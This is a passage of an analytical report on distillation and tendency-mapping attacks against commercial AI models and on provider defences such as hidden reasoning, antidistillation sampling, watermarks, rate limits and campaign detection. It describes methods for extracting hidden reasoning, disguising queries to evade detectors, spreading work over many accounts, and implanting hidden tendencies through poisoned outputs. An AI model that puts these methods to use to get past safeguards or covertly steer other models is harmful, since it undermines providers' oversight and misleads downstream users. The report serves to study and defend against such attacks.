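The campaigns show that a company like Alibaba could collect enough answers to map a model's tendencies in detail. Measuring 500 tendencies to within two percentage points takes about 1.2 million answers, which Alibaba could have collected in less than half a day at its peak rate. Moonshot and DeepSeek also had many requests from real customers, so they wouldn't have needed to invent test questions.

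None of the disclosures describes anyone mapping a model's tendencies through its API and using the map to steer another model's training, but that is weak evidence that nobody did. Providers look for large, repetitive campaigns, and 2,400 questions about one tendency would be easy to miss among millions of requests. A laboratory might not need to send any new queries for the provider to detect. It could count the refusals or flattering replies in transcripts it had already collected, or bought from a vendor as SenseTime did.

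## Changing what the API returns

Because a small campaign can go undetected, providers also use output perturbation, which means changing what the API returns so that it is less useful for mapping or training. The mildest forms round or withhold token probabilities without changing the answer. Others hide the reasoning trace or replace it with a summary. A stronger form changes the wording of answers so that a model trained on them learns poorly. A provider can also reserve its most damaging changes, such as deliberately worse answers, for accounts it suspects of copying.

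### Rounding and withholding probabilities

If a model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time, an API that rounds probabilities to the nearest tenth still reveals that rate to within five percentage points in a single call. Estimating it that closely from text answers would take about 385 of them. Rounding hides rare behaviour better. A probability of one in 10,000 rounds to zero, so a prober would have to collect about 30,000 answers to have a good chance of seeing the behaviour.

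Withholding the probabilities altogether makes mapping harder but doesn't prevent it. It probably does more to hinder trait transfer, since the student models in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments needed the teacher's probabilities to learn its triggered refusals.

Some early defences falsified the probabilities instead, an approach called prediction poisoning. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes several examples. A 2021 method for image classifiers trained a "nasty teacher" whose corrupted scores made it hard to copy, and follow-up work found that returning only the few highest scores also tended to harm distillation. But if the same input always gets the same altered scores, an adversary can learn to reverse the alteration from enough examples. A 2025 defence therefore monitored each user's queries and altered the scores only after the queries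 crossed a threshold. These methods offer little protection when the adversary trains on text alone.

### How much hidden reasoning teaches

Hiding the reasoning trace doesn't change the final answer, but it removes some of the most valuable training text. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, describes an experiment on how much difference this makes. A teacher model from the same class as GPT-6 Astra did coding and defensive security work. OpenAI then trained two students from the same starting model, one on the teacher's full reasoning traces and the other on the summaries that customers see. Both students then had a short round of reinforcement learning.

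The table shows their scores on two tests of cybersecurity skill, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting known flaws in programs such as web browsers. The large reasoning budget was about 520,000 tokens and the small one about 16,000, by OpenAI's weighted count.

| Test, stage and reasoning budget | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
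|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning, large | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning, large | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning, large | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, large | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, small | 18.0% | 13.6% |

The student trained on full traces did better than the one trained on summaries when both could reason at length, but worse with the small budget, perhaps because it had learned to reason verbosely and used up the budget. OpenAI concludes that hiding exact traces limits how much ability a copier gains, and plans to repeat the test with other students and training methods.

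With the large budget, the student trained on summaries finished with 73% of the other student's score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. Some of that performance must have come from the base model and the reinforcement learning, so these figures don't show how much the student learned from the summaries. But *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that students trained on summaries from commercial models did gain some ability. It also describes a method called trace inversion, in which another model reconstructs detailed reasoning from the summary and the answer, and the student trains on the reconstruction.

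### Getting the hidden reasoning out

Hiding a reasoning trace works only if customers can't get the model to reveal it. In the campaign against OpenAI that began in July 2026, people took encrypted reasoning from one conversation, moved it into another and had a model write it out in readable form, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI says they didn't break its encryption or get into its databases.

OpenAI has since trained its models to refuse such requests. It has also added classifiers that check the customer's input and the model's output, including any text the model sends to outside tools. GPT-6.2 ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it, so if a customer edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it. OpenAI also stops older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of newer ones.

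To test these changes, OpenAI had six attacker models try to extract reasoning. The attackers had only the information an outside customer would have, and could adapt their approach to the target's replies. They extracted reasoning from an earlier question in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For the question the target was currently answering, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The test measures resistance only to the attacks these six models tried. Because both the target model and its defences had changed, the test doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

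A low average success rate can also hide a serious weakness. If one method in 500 always worked and the rest never did, the average would be 0.2%, but an attacker who found that method could use it for every request. The unnamed laboratory in Anthropic's September report searched for working methods in much this way. How long such a method keeps working depends on how quickly the provider notices it. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI turns the attacks it catches into regression tests to check that later versions still resist them.

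### Antidistillation sampling

A provider that wants customers to see its model's reasoning can try to make that reasoning harmful to train on. Savani and colleagues do this by choosing each token partly by how much it would damage a student model trained on it.

The provider doesn't know which student an adversary will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, or proxy. It measures the proxy's error ℓ on a set of worked problems and calculates the gradient *g*, the direction in which a change to the proxy's weights θ would raise that error fastest. It then makes two copies of the proxy. One moves a short distance ε in that direction and becomes slightly worse, while the other moves the opposite way and becomes slightly better. The estimated harm of each possible next token is

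Δ(token) = [log p(token | text so far; θ + εg) − log p(token | text so far; θ − εg)] / 2ε

This is positive if the worse copy is more likely to write the token than the better one. A student that learns to write such tokens should move towards the worse copy. The teacher then draws its next token with a probability proportional to

exp(log p_T(token | text so far) / τ + λΔ(token))

Here p_T is the teacher's own probability, the temperature τ controls how random the sampling is, and λ sets the strength of the defence. If λ is zero, the teacher samples as usual.

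For example, suppose τ is 1 and only three tokens are possible. The method multiplies each token's probability by e^(λΔ), then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

| Token | Teacher's probability | λΔ | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 50% | −0.5 | 0.61 | 31% |
| "then" | 40% | 0 | 1.00 | 41% |
| "anyway" | 10% | 1.0 | 2.72 | 28% |

"Anyway" becomes almost three times as likely because learning it would harm the student most. A token the teacher would almost never write stays rare unless its harm score is very high, which is meant to keep the text plausible.

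In the main experiments, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The proxy was a smaller Qwen model and the student was Llama 3.2 3B, so the harm had to carry over to a different model family. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the teacher scored 72% and a student trained on its ordinary traces reached 52%. When the defence was strong enough to lower the teacher's accuracy by 4%, the student's score fell to as low as 40%. When Savani and colleagues instead raised the temperature until the teacher's accuracy fell by the same amount, the student still scored about 52%.

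On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowering the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% reduced the student's from 65% to 56%. As a control, the researchers shuffled the harm estimates between tokens and flipped some signs, which kept the changes the same size but made them random. They take the comparison as evidence that the estimates contain information about what harms a student.

Stronger protection degrades the teacher's output more. To make distillation leave the student worse off than no distillation at all, Savani and colleagues had to let the teacher's accuracy fall to about 70%. At that level, some of the reasoning broke down. In one sample, the teacher responded to a question about a painter's sales with stray words like "fiber" and "Aldo", then solved the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) calls this "anti-distillation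 hacking", because the final answer stays right while the reasoning becomes hard to use. It also reports traces that switched to another language partway through an English question. A test that scores only the teacher's final answers would miss this damage.

The method also runs the proxy twice for every token, which roughly doubles the computation when the proxy is about half the teacher's size.

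### Confusing or shortening the reasoning

Defensive output generation (DOGe) builds the alteration into the teacher's weights, so it adds no computation when the model answers. In *DOGe*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) retrain only the last layer, which scores every token. The training rewards the teacher for correct answers and for making its token probabilities differ from those of a proxy student. The second reward applies only to the reasoning, so it doesn't directly push the model towards wrong final answers.

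Li and colleagues used mathematics problems for this training, which changed the teachers' scores on four tests by between −2.4 and +2.1 percentage points. Scores fell by 8 to 39 points for students trained on the defended answers. The largest drop was for Gemma 3 1B on a test of common sense, which the defensive training hadn't covered. But the paper describes the baseline both as a student distilled from the undefended teacher and as a student before any distillation, so it's unclear exactly what the drops measure. The defense's strength also needs careful tuning, because teacher and student both scored close to zero when Li and colleagues raised it to about three times the default.

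The defended teacher usually hesitated more and repeated its checks, and in rare cases its reasoning became meaningless. A student would presumably learn to hesitate too, so a defence meant to reduce the student's ability may also pass on this tendency.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) describes TraceGuard, which deletes reasoning instead of rewriting it. The method builds on the finding that a few sentences in a trace have an unusually large influence on what follows. These "thought anchors" often make a plan or question an earlier step, and many begin with words like "Wait" or "Hmm". TraceGuard looks for sentences with such openings and, after the teacher has finished, deletes up to a set number of them. A later version, TARS, finds the anchors by measuring how strongly later parts of the trace draw on each sentence.

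Hartman and colleagues compared TraceGuard with antidistillation sampling on MATH, a harder mathematics test, using a 7-billion-parameter teacher and Llama 3.2 3B as the student.

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 20.9% |
| Antidistillation sampling, weakest setting | 60.0% | 16.2% |
| Antidistillation sampling, strongest setting | 46.9% | 14.3% |
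| TraceGuard, up to 10 sentences | 66.9% | 18.2% |
| TraceGuard, up to 20 sentences | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| TraceGuard, up to 50 sentences | 66.9% | 15.8% |

TraceGuard can't lower the teacher's accuracy, because it edits the trace only after the teacher has produced its answer. But at its strongest setting it removed about 35% of the text and left the student with three-quarters of its accuracy. The edited traces stayed much closer to the originals in wording than traces from antidistillation sampling did. They were also less predictable to another language model than the originals, which could help an adversary find them. TraceGuard doesn't work on a teacher that rarely uses the words it looks for.

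All three methods alter the reasoning that an API returns, but the leading American providers already hide theirs. A provider could apply the same ideas to summaries or final answers, but customers read and use those, so it would have less room to make them confusing.

### Students that adapt

These experiments mostly used adversaries that train on everything they collect, but an adversary can instead pick out the useful answers. The student that Allouah and colleagues tested estimates a value *v* for each trace, which is high if training on the trace would reduce the student's errors on problems like its target problems. It then weights the trace in proportion to e^(ηv), where η controls how selective it is. A trace that gets stuck repeating "raiding" receives little weight compared with a clear one.

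On GSM8K and MATH, this raised students' accuracy against the strongest defences by roughly 50% in relative terms, so a student at 20% would reach 30%. Allouah and colleagues call their results a lower bound on how much a defence reveals, because their student only reweighted the traces it already had. An adversary could also send new queries.

Their mathematics explains why selection works. The best defence makes each answer e^(−λv) times as common as before, up to rescaling, and the student's best response is to multiply that answer's weight by e^(ηv). If both sides estimate *v* in the same way and η equals λ, the two factors cancel and the student trains as if there were no defence. For example, if the provider makes a useful answer a third as common, a student that recognises it can count it three times. A real student has a limited number of answers and can only approximate *v*, so it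 won't recover everything.

Allouah and colleagues also propose a faster defence, in which the teacher avoids tokens that it rates much more highly than a small proxy does. On GSM8K, this defence took about 1.6 times as long as ordinary generation, compared with 2.9 times for the leading method, and its traces seemed more readable. The leading method gave better protection, but its advantage shrank considerably against the adaptive student.

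Attempts to clean the data can fail. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tested a defence that corrupts the style of the reasoning, then used a program called DIPPER to reword the text and reorder its sentences. Student models trained on the reworded traces still did poorly on GSM8K, so an adversary can't rely on simple paraphrasing.

An adversary may do better to ignore the defended reasoning and use the final answers, which have to stay useful to customers. *DistillGuard* suggests that an adversary could check each answer with a solver or test cases, discard the wrong ones, and train the student to write its own reasoning that leads to the right answers. It hasn't tested these strategies and calls its measurements an upper bound on the protection the defences offer.

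### Averaging out the noise

Repeated queries weaken any defence that relies on random noise. If an API adds a random error of about ten percentage points to each reported probability, the average of 100 reports will be off by about one point. Repeating a question can also help correct for wrong answers. If each answer is independently right 70% of the time, the majority of five will be right about 84% of the time.

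If a provider adds random error to its API's answers, it can stop a customer from averaging the error away by repeating a question if it uses the same error each time. Hartman and colleagues mention a method that also makes similar prompts from different accounts share their randomness, so an adversary gains less from spreading queries over many accounts. Sharing randomness makes repeated answers less varied, but an adversary can still average over many unrelated prompts.

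Antidistillation sampling is harder to average away because it pushes the text in a consistent direction. An adversary who repeats a query learns how the model answers with the defence, not how it would answer without the defence. But an adversary who plans to train on the defended answers needs to measure the defended behaviour anyway.

### Whether these defences stop mapping or trait transfer

Savani, Li, Hartman and their colleagues designed their defences to protect abilities, and measured how accurately the students answered test questions. A student that does worse at mathematics could still pick up the teacher's habit of flattering users. In earlier experiments by Gudibande and colleagues, students learned ChatGPT's confident tone while getting many facts wrong.

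Rewriting may not remove hidden traits either. In Phantom Transfer, Draganov and colleagues couldn't reliably remove the sentiment by rewriting the answers. They didn't test antidistillation methods, but their results show that an answer can be substantially reworded and still pass on a preference. A direct test of those methods would measure the student's refusals, flattery and opinions as well as its accuracy.

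These changes hinder mapping even less, because most tendencies show in the final answer. TraceGuard doesn't alter final answers, so it doesn't affect a refusal rate calculated from them. An adversary can still measure how often a model refuses when its reasoning is hidden, though it is harder to learn why the model refused a request.

A provider could make the map inaccurate only by changing the behaviour that the prober is measuring. Suppose a model refuses 30% of a set of requests, and the provider makes it also refuse a random tenth of the remainder. The prober sees a rate of 37% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1). But the model would now also refuse a tenth of the harmless requests that it normally always answers, so the prober can measure the extra refusals there and correct for them. Honest customers would also have a less reliable product.

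### What honest users lose

Even when hiding a model's reasoning works as a defence, it also withholds useful information from paying customers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that people who run AI agents need the reasoning they pay for, because it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Without it, a bad process can run longer before anyone notices. Providers can still monitor the hidden reasoning, but they know less about each customer's business than the customer does.

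Binding the reasoning to the conversation affects ordinary developers too. Many programs shorten a long conversation by summarising old messages or cutting the results of earlier steps. With GPT-6.2, these edits make the API discard the later reasoning, so the model has to redo it. 日本時事新聞 reports that this can increase costs and delays and make answers worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without editing it, or to use its own tool for shortening conversations.

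According to the same report, Anthropic said in October 2026 that its new defences had cut the amount of reasoning people extracted on its own platform to between a tenth and less than a hundredth of the previous level. It also said the defences mistakenly blocked fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. That could still be nearly 1,000 in every million, and Anthropic charges for blocked requests.

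Altering answers only for suspected accounts spares most customers but is worse for those the provider suspects by mistake. If 100 of a provider's 100,000 accounts are copying the model, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 90 copiers and 999 honest customers. More than nine in ten flagged accounts would therefore belong to honest customers. These customers might not notice that their answers are subtly worse until the answers cause a problem, whereas they would notice losing access and could complain.

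Safety researchers would be at particular risk of receiving altered answers from a provider, because their audits can look much like an adversary's probing. If that happened, they would publish measurements of behaviour that other customers never see.

### When the provider steers the copier

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". The stated purpose is to reduce what the copiers gain. A provider could follow the advice by making the answers less detailed or less correct.

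The provider could also alter its answers to give the copier's model a tendency the provider has chosen. This would reverse the usual threat, since the target's owner would be steering the adversary's model. By the definition used here, the provider would also be poisoning that model's training data.

Phantom Transfer suggests that a provider could implant a tendency in a student model by adding a hidden system prompt to suspected accounts, so that every answer carried a faint preference that was hard to filter out. Antidistillation sampling offers another way. Savani and colleagues point out that the error ℓ can measure any ability the provider wants to influence, and that the method works in reverse if the goal is to lower the error. A provider could therefore define ℓ as the proxy's failure to show some tendency, then favour tokens that reduce ℓ. Savani and colleagues tested the method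 only on the accuracy of students' answers, so whether it could implant a tendency is unknown.

Either method would give uncertain results. The effects of Phantom Transfer varied widely between models and grew with the poisoned share of the data. If a company collected answers evenly through 1,000 accounts and the provider suspected only 100 of them, about a tenth of the answers would carry the preference. To have a strong effect, the provider would have to identify most of the accounts, and it could then close them instead.

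Closing accounts tells the copier that the provider has noticed, whereas altered answers might keep it busy with bad data for longer. But a copier can test for altered answers by sending the same questions through an account the provider has no reason to suspect. If the answers to checkable questions were right 90% of the time on that account and 80% on the other, about 200 questions on each would give an 80% chance of noticing the difference. Subtle preferences would be harder to find, because no answer key exists for them.

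The altered answers could also reach people uninvolved in the copying. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed Claude's replies on to their own customers, and proxy services mix the laboratories' queries with those of unrelated users. If a provider put flaws in the code it returned, some of these people would run the flawed code. Data vendors sell transcripts, and developers publish datasets of model answers, so a planted tendency could end up in models whose makers never broke the provider's rules. The public would use those models without knowing that another company had influenced the models' behavior.

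A provider might use the same methods to make copies of its model keep the original's safeguards. The earlier experiments on refusals suggest this would be difficult, and someone copying the model could delete any refusals before training.

### Watermarks as evidence of copying

A provider can instead plant a harmless tendency that serves only as evidence. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's text that someone with a secret key can detect. In one well-known design, the key and the preceding text determine how the vocabulary is split in half at each step, and the model slightly favours the tokens in one half. Watermarked text therefore takes more of its tokens from the favoured halves than the roughly 50% expected in ordinary text. A student model trained on enough watermarked answers may learn the same bias.

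The provider can then test the student with ordinary queries. If 51% of its tokens came from the chosen halves, a sample of 40,000 tokens would be four standard errors above the expected 50%. Chance would produce a result that high about once in 30,000 tests. At 500 tokens per answer, the sample takes only 80 answers, though a real test would need more because tokens in the same answer aren't fully independent. The provider should also run the test on models that never trained on its answers, since their text might not split exactly in half.

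*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) combines a defence with a watermark by rewriting the teacher's reasoning so that it teaches less well and leaves a mark the provider can verify. Hartman and colleagues describe two methods for this rewriting. One uses a language model instructed to make the traces less useful for distillation, and the other changes individual tokens to increase a proxy student's errors. Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting traces like this can seriously reduce their quality.

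A watermark doesn't prevent copying, and the adversary may be able to remove it. Rewording the answers with another model would replace many of the tokens that carry the pattern. An adversary could also mix in text from other sources, which should weaken the bias, so the provider would need more answers to detect it.

A watermark that survives in the student model would be better evidence than a model calling itself Claude. Chatbot text on the public internet could teach a model the wrong name, but an unmarked source is very unlikely to match a secret key. The provider's own watermarked answers can also spread online, so finding the mark wouldn't prove that the developer collected them without permission. Using a different key for each group of accounts would help, because the provider could see which group's answers had reached the student.

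This could provide some of the evidence about training that the disclosed campaigns lack. A match wouldn't show how much the answers had improved the student model, or whether the student had learned anything else from the teacher.

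## Query limits, identity checks and the detection of campaigns

Altered answers and watermarks affect an adversary only after the API has replied. Providers also try to control who can send queries and how many, and they look for groups of accounts that work together.

### What a rate limit bounds

A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens one account can send in a given time, but not how many accounts an adversary uses, how long they keep querying, or how much each answer reveals. It also applies to only one company's service, so an adversary who reaches the developer's limit may be able to query the same model through a cloud provider.

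In the disclosed campaigns, the average account sent relatively few requests. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 came from about 24,000 accounts, or about 670 each. At the peak of the July campaign against OpenAI, the average was only about four requests per user. OpenAI counted only requests that fitted the extraction pattern, so the same users may have sent others. Still, a limit low enough to stop an account from sending four requests would be too strict for ordinary customers.

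Suppose a provider allowed each account 100 queries a day, or 3,000 in 30 days. The table shows how many accounts an adversary would need to finish various jobs in that time.

| Job | Queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Measure one refusal rate to within five points | 385 | 1 |
| Measure one refusal rate to within two points | 2,400 | 1 |
| Have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 behaviour | 30,000 | 10 |
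| Collect answers to a million training prompts | 1,000,000 | about 333 |
| Measure 500 tendencies separately, to within two points each | 1,200,000 | 400 |

The limit therefore hinders copying much more than narrow mapping. A very broad map takes as many accounts as copying if the prober collects separate answers for each tendency, but 40 accounts would be enough if each answer helped to measure ten tendencies.

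A limit of ten queries a day would multiply most of these numbers by eight to ten, but it would also make the API useless to most businesses. If a shop's assistant answers 5,000 questions a day, the provider has to allow it at least 5,000 queries a day. An adversary with one account like that could send 30,000 mapping queries in six days.

Quick bans have a similar weakness. They cut off a copier's supply of data, but a prober may already have finished by then. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic has closed some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack. At one query a second, an account could send 7,200 queries in two hours, enough to measure three refusal rates to within two percentage points each.

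### Raising the price of accounts and queries

A limit on each account matters only if accounts are hard to get. Identity checks make this harder by requiring a phone number, a payment card or proof that a business exists. If passing the checks cost an adversary $50 per account, the 333 accounts needed to collect a million answers would cost about $16,700. That would add substantially to the price of the answers themselves, which would be about $22,000 without reasoning at the Fable 5.2 prices quoted earlier. The ten accounts needed for 30,000 mapping queries would cost only $500.

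Providers have tightened these checks where they saw the most abuse. In February 2026, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it said people exploit most often to set up fraudulent accounts. In early November, OpenAI began to limit how many paid ChatGPT accounts can share a device or a payment card, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (机器之心, 2026). 日本時事新聞 reports that since November 20, OpenAI has also required companies to pass a review before reselling direct access to its models. Companies that only build an OpenAI model into their own apps don't need approval.

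Checks like these don't help when the identity is genuine but belongs to someone else. CNAS describes a service that Microsoft sued in December 2024 for reselling stolen credentials that gave access to OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. To the provider, such traffic appears to come from a real customer with a payment history. CNAS also found that CloseAI, a Chinese reseller, lists a "ban cost" alongside its ordinary operating expenses. Bans make access more expensive for a business like that, but they don't end it.

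Stricter rules for new accounts can also make old ones more valuable. According to 许, Anthropic has stopped API accounts created after August 31, 2026 from editing the history of a conversation with its newer models. Anyone who wanted to extract hidden reasoning by editing the history would presumably pay more for an older account.

A provider can also charge for requests it blocks, which makes it more expensive to search for weaknesses in its safeguards by trial and error. Anthropic has done this since September 24, as long as the safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. It also tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Charging for blocked requests doesn't make it more expensive to probe a model with ordinary medical or coding questions, because the safeguards don't block them.

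Proof of work requires a customer's computer to solve a puzzle before it can read the model's output (*On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, 2022). In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), Dziedzic and colleagues made the puzzle harder for queries that reveal more about the model. They measured how much queries reveal with tools from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much an output gives away about the data behind it. In their tests on classifiers, the puzzles multiplied the computing effort by up to 100 for someone copying the model and by at most two for an ordinary user.

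A hundredfold increase in computing effort can still cost little. If every query in a campaign required solving a puzzle that took 100 seconds on one processor core, a million queries would take about 27,800 core-hours, or about $1,400 at five cents an hour. The answers would cost far more. The puzzles for 2,400 mapping queries would add about $3. An AI laboratory also has more spare computing power than most honest customers.

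Extending the scheme to language models would be difficult because a provider would need to know which queries reveal the most about the model. Honest programmers want an excellent solution to a hard programming problem just as much as someone trying to copy the model does. Queries used to map a model's tendencies are even harder to assess, because one answer to a question about headaches reveals almost nothing about how often the model refuses medical questions. The prober learns that rate only by combining many such answers.

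### Who sees which signals

CNAS sorts the evidence that could reveal a campaign into four kinds. The table gives examples of each and shows how a reseller or proxy affects what the company running the model can see.

| Signal | Examples | Effect of a reseller or proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The requests and the model's answers | None, because the request has to reach the model |
| Identity | Name, payment method, credentials, account age | Replaces the customer's details with its own or with bought ones |
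| Network | IP address, location, use of anonymising services | Replaces the original address |
| Behaviour | Volume, repeated templates, sudden moves to new models | Splits the traffic up or mixes it with other people's |

A developer sees nearly all of these when a customer uses the developer's own API. If the customer reaches the model through a cloud company, that company sees them instead. Amazon, for example, promises customers that it won't share their inputs or the models' outputs with the companies that made the models. Anthropic may therefore see little or nothing of a campaign that reaches Claude through Amazon.

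Some intermediaries, which CNAS calls token mixers, route each request to one of several models, often to get the best price. A commercial one, such as OpenRouter, knows who its customers are, but it can give the company running the model its own credentials and network address instead of theirs. It also spreads one customer's requests over several companies, so none of them sees the full volume. Anyone can run similar open-source software on their own machines, and then no independent company holds the identity records that the model companies lack.

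Resellers that CNAS calls transfer stations sell unauthorised access, mostly to customers in China. They have the least reason to help detect campaigns, because hiding customers is part of their service. They also carry a lot of ordinary traffic. CNAS reports that the largest reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Blocking a station's addresses may also block legitimate businesses that use the same cloud servers.

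The prompts are therefore the only signal that intermediaries can't hide from the model's operator. They reveal a good deal about bulk copying. Anthropic's example is a request for an "expert data analyst" to give insights backed by complete reasoning, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive in bulk. But a mapping project may send only a few thousand requests, and honest companies send similar ones. For example, a business choosing between two models may put the same 2,000 questions to both, then repeat them whenever either changes.

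Companies could recover some of the missing information by sharing what they know with each other. According to eSecurity Planet, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers share intelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic already pass some clues to others in the industry. CNAS identifies two legal obstacles to sharing. Companies worry that cooperating with competitors could break antitrust law, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what they may disclose about customers. The Act has an exception for protecting a provider's "rights or property", but lawyers haven't settled how far it covers routine sharing across the industry.

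CNAS suggests that companies share hashes (short codes calculated from text) of suspicious prompts, so they can look for matches without showing each other what a customer wrote. But changing a single letter of a prompt completely changes an ordinary hash. To match prompts that differ slightly, the companies would need a hash that gives similar texts similar codes, and those codes could reveal more about honest customers' prompts.

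### Bans and error rates

OpenAI looks for links between the requests and details of different accounts. When it decides that a group of accounts has broken the rules, it bans them all. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week this way, and that the number rose sharply in the summer of 2026.

Anthropic uses classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning, and separate tools to detect coordination. In DeepSeek's case, the clues included shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and synchronised timing, which suggested that someone was spreading one workload across many accounts. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, according to 许.

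These figures show how active the providers are but don't measure their accuracy, which depends on how many honest accounts they ban and how many campaigns they miss. OpenAI has published neither rate. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's November document also doesn't include how often its defences block legitimate requests. If 1% of 10,000 weekly bans were mistakes, OpenAI would wrongly ban 100 customers a week, but nobody outside the company knows the true rate.

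Anthropic has published one error rate, under 0.1% for wrongly blocked requests. It doesn't measure how often Anthropic bans the wrong account. It is also an average, so a developer whose program asks the model to explain earlier steps could be wrongly blocked by the classifier far more often than one who only translates menus.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports a sharp fall in extracted reasoning, based on what the company calls early evidence. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so part of the fall could come from distillers who found a less visible method. Anthropic also notes that distillers could move to a less protected model from another company.

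A provider could estimate how much it misses by hiring outsiders to run test campaigns without telling the detection team. If the team caught 12 of 20 campaigns, the provider would estimate that it misses roughly 40% of campaigns like those. CNAS recommends that the industry pay for penetration testing of this general kind. The tests should include small mapping projects as well as bulk copying, because none of the providers' published figures measure how well they detect mapping.

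Companies also have a financial reason not to search too hard for distillers, who pay for their queries. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by turning them away. At the Fable 5.2 prices, each trillion tokens would bring in between $8 million and $40 million, though many of the requests were probably for cheaper models. CNAS thinks developers still have strong incentives to act, because helping a competitor costs them more than they earn from the sales. The incentive is weaker for a cloud company, which can sell access to whichever models are popular.

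### Queries that look ordinary

One of the best-known automatic tests for model copying is PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues introduced in 2019 for image classifiers. It measures the distance from each new query to the closest earlier one. Ordinary customers send mostly unrelated pictures, and the distances roughly follow a bell curve. Someone who tries to copy the model by sending small variations of the same pictures produces a different curve, which sets off an alarm.

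*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tests PRADA and two other detectors, SEAT and MMD, on language models. SEAT looks for queries that are suspiciously similar to each other, and MMD is a standard statistical measure of how much two sets of examples differ. All three examine only the queries, not the model's answers or whether the customer later trained another model on those answers.

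An adversary can defeat such tests if it can learn what it wants from queries that look ordinary. Canetti and Karchmer (2021) studied this problem in *Covert Learning*. For example, suppose a model reads four bits and has a secret list of positions. It returns 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. The query 0001 would reveal whether the fourth position is on the list, but a detector might watch for queries with a single 1. The adversary can instead send a random query, such as 1011, and then 1010, which differs only in the fourth bit. If the two answers differ, the fourth position is on the list.

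Each of those queries looks random by itself, but a detector that compared them would find them similar. Canetti and Karchmer found ways to hide such relationships. Their method relies on a problem called learning parity with noise, which involves recovering a secret string of bits from many equations about it, some of them false. Cryptographers believe that no fast program can solve this problem, or even distinguish the equations from random bits. If they are right, no fast detector can distinguish the disguised queries from random ones.

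Karchmer (2023) studied observational defences, which examine the distribution of a customer's queries to decide whether the customer is copying the model, in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*. Karchmer proved that no fast defence of this kind can both let ordinary customers through and reliably prevent copying if a small decision tree could do the model's job. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple questions about the input. The proof relies on a strong version of the assumption that learning parity with noise is hard.

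The theorem doesn't apply directly to a commercial language model. Nobody has shown that a small decision tree could reproduce one, and the disguised queries resemble random bits rather than the sentences a chatbot's customers send. The theorem also covers only defences that rely on analysing queries. A provider can notice that 50 accounts share a payment card, however ordinary their questions are.

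The result may come closer to describing a single tendency. For example, a model might refuse requests that mention malware and ask for working code, unless the user claims to be a teacher. A small decision tree can express that rule, and an adversary could work it out by sending natural requests with random combinations of these features and studying the answers. But real refusals depend on wording in many other ways, and nobody seems to have proved a comparable result for natural text.

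For many maps, an adversary doesn't need cryptography at all. Suppose its prompts come from the same distribution as an honest customer's. No test of the prompts can then catch the adversary more often than it wrongly flags the honest customer, because there is no difference to find. More generally, let *d* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of prompts. If an account sends *n* independent prompts, any test must satisfy

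detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ *nd*

With *d* at 0.001 and 100 prompts per account, the right-hand side is 0.1, so a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts could catch at most 11% of the adversary's. If the provider can link 24 of the adversary's accounts, it has 2,400 prompts to examine, and the formula no longer sets a useful limit. Adversaries spread their queries over many accounts for this reason, and providers work hard to link them.

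Imitating an honest customer's prompts can be difficult because real customers tend to ask about particular subjects. A law firm asks about law, so an account that asks about everything may stand out. But resold accounts also cover a wide mix of subjects, and a company that forwards its own customers' requests doesn't have to imitate anyone. Imitation also works only for tendencies that show up in everyday use. To find a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers, an adversary has to send a great many ordinary prompts or fewer unusual ones, and either could attract attention.

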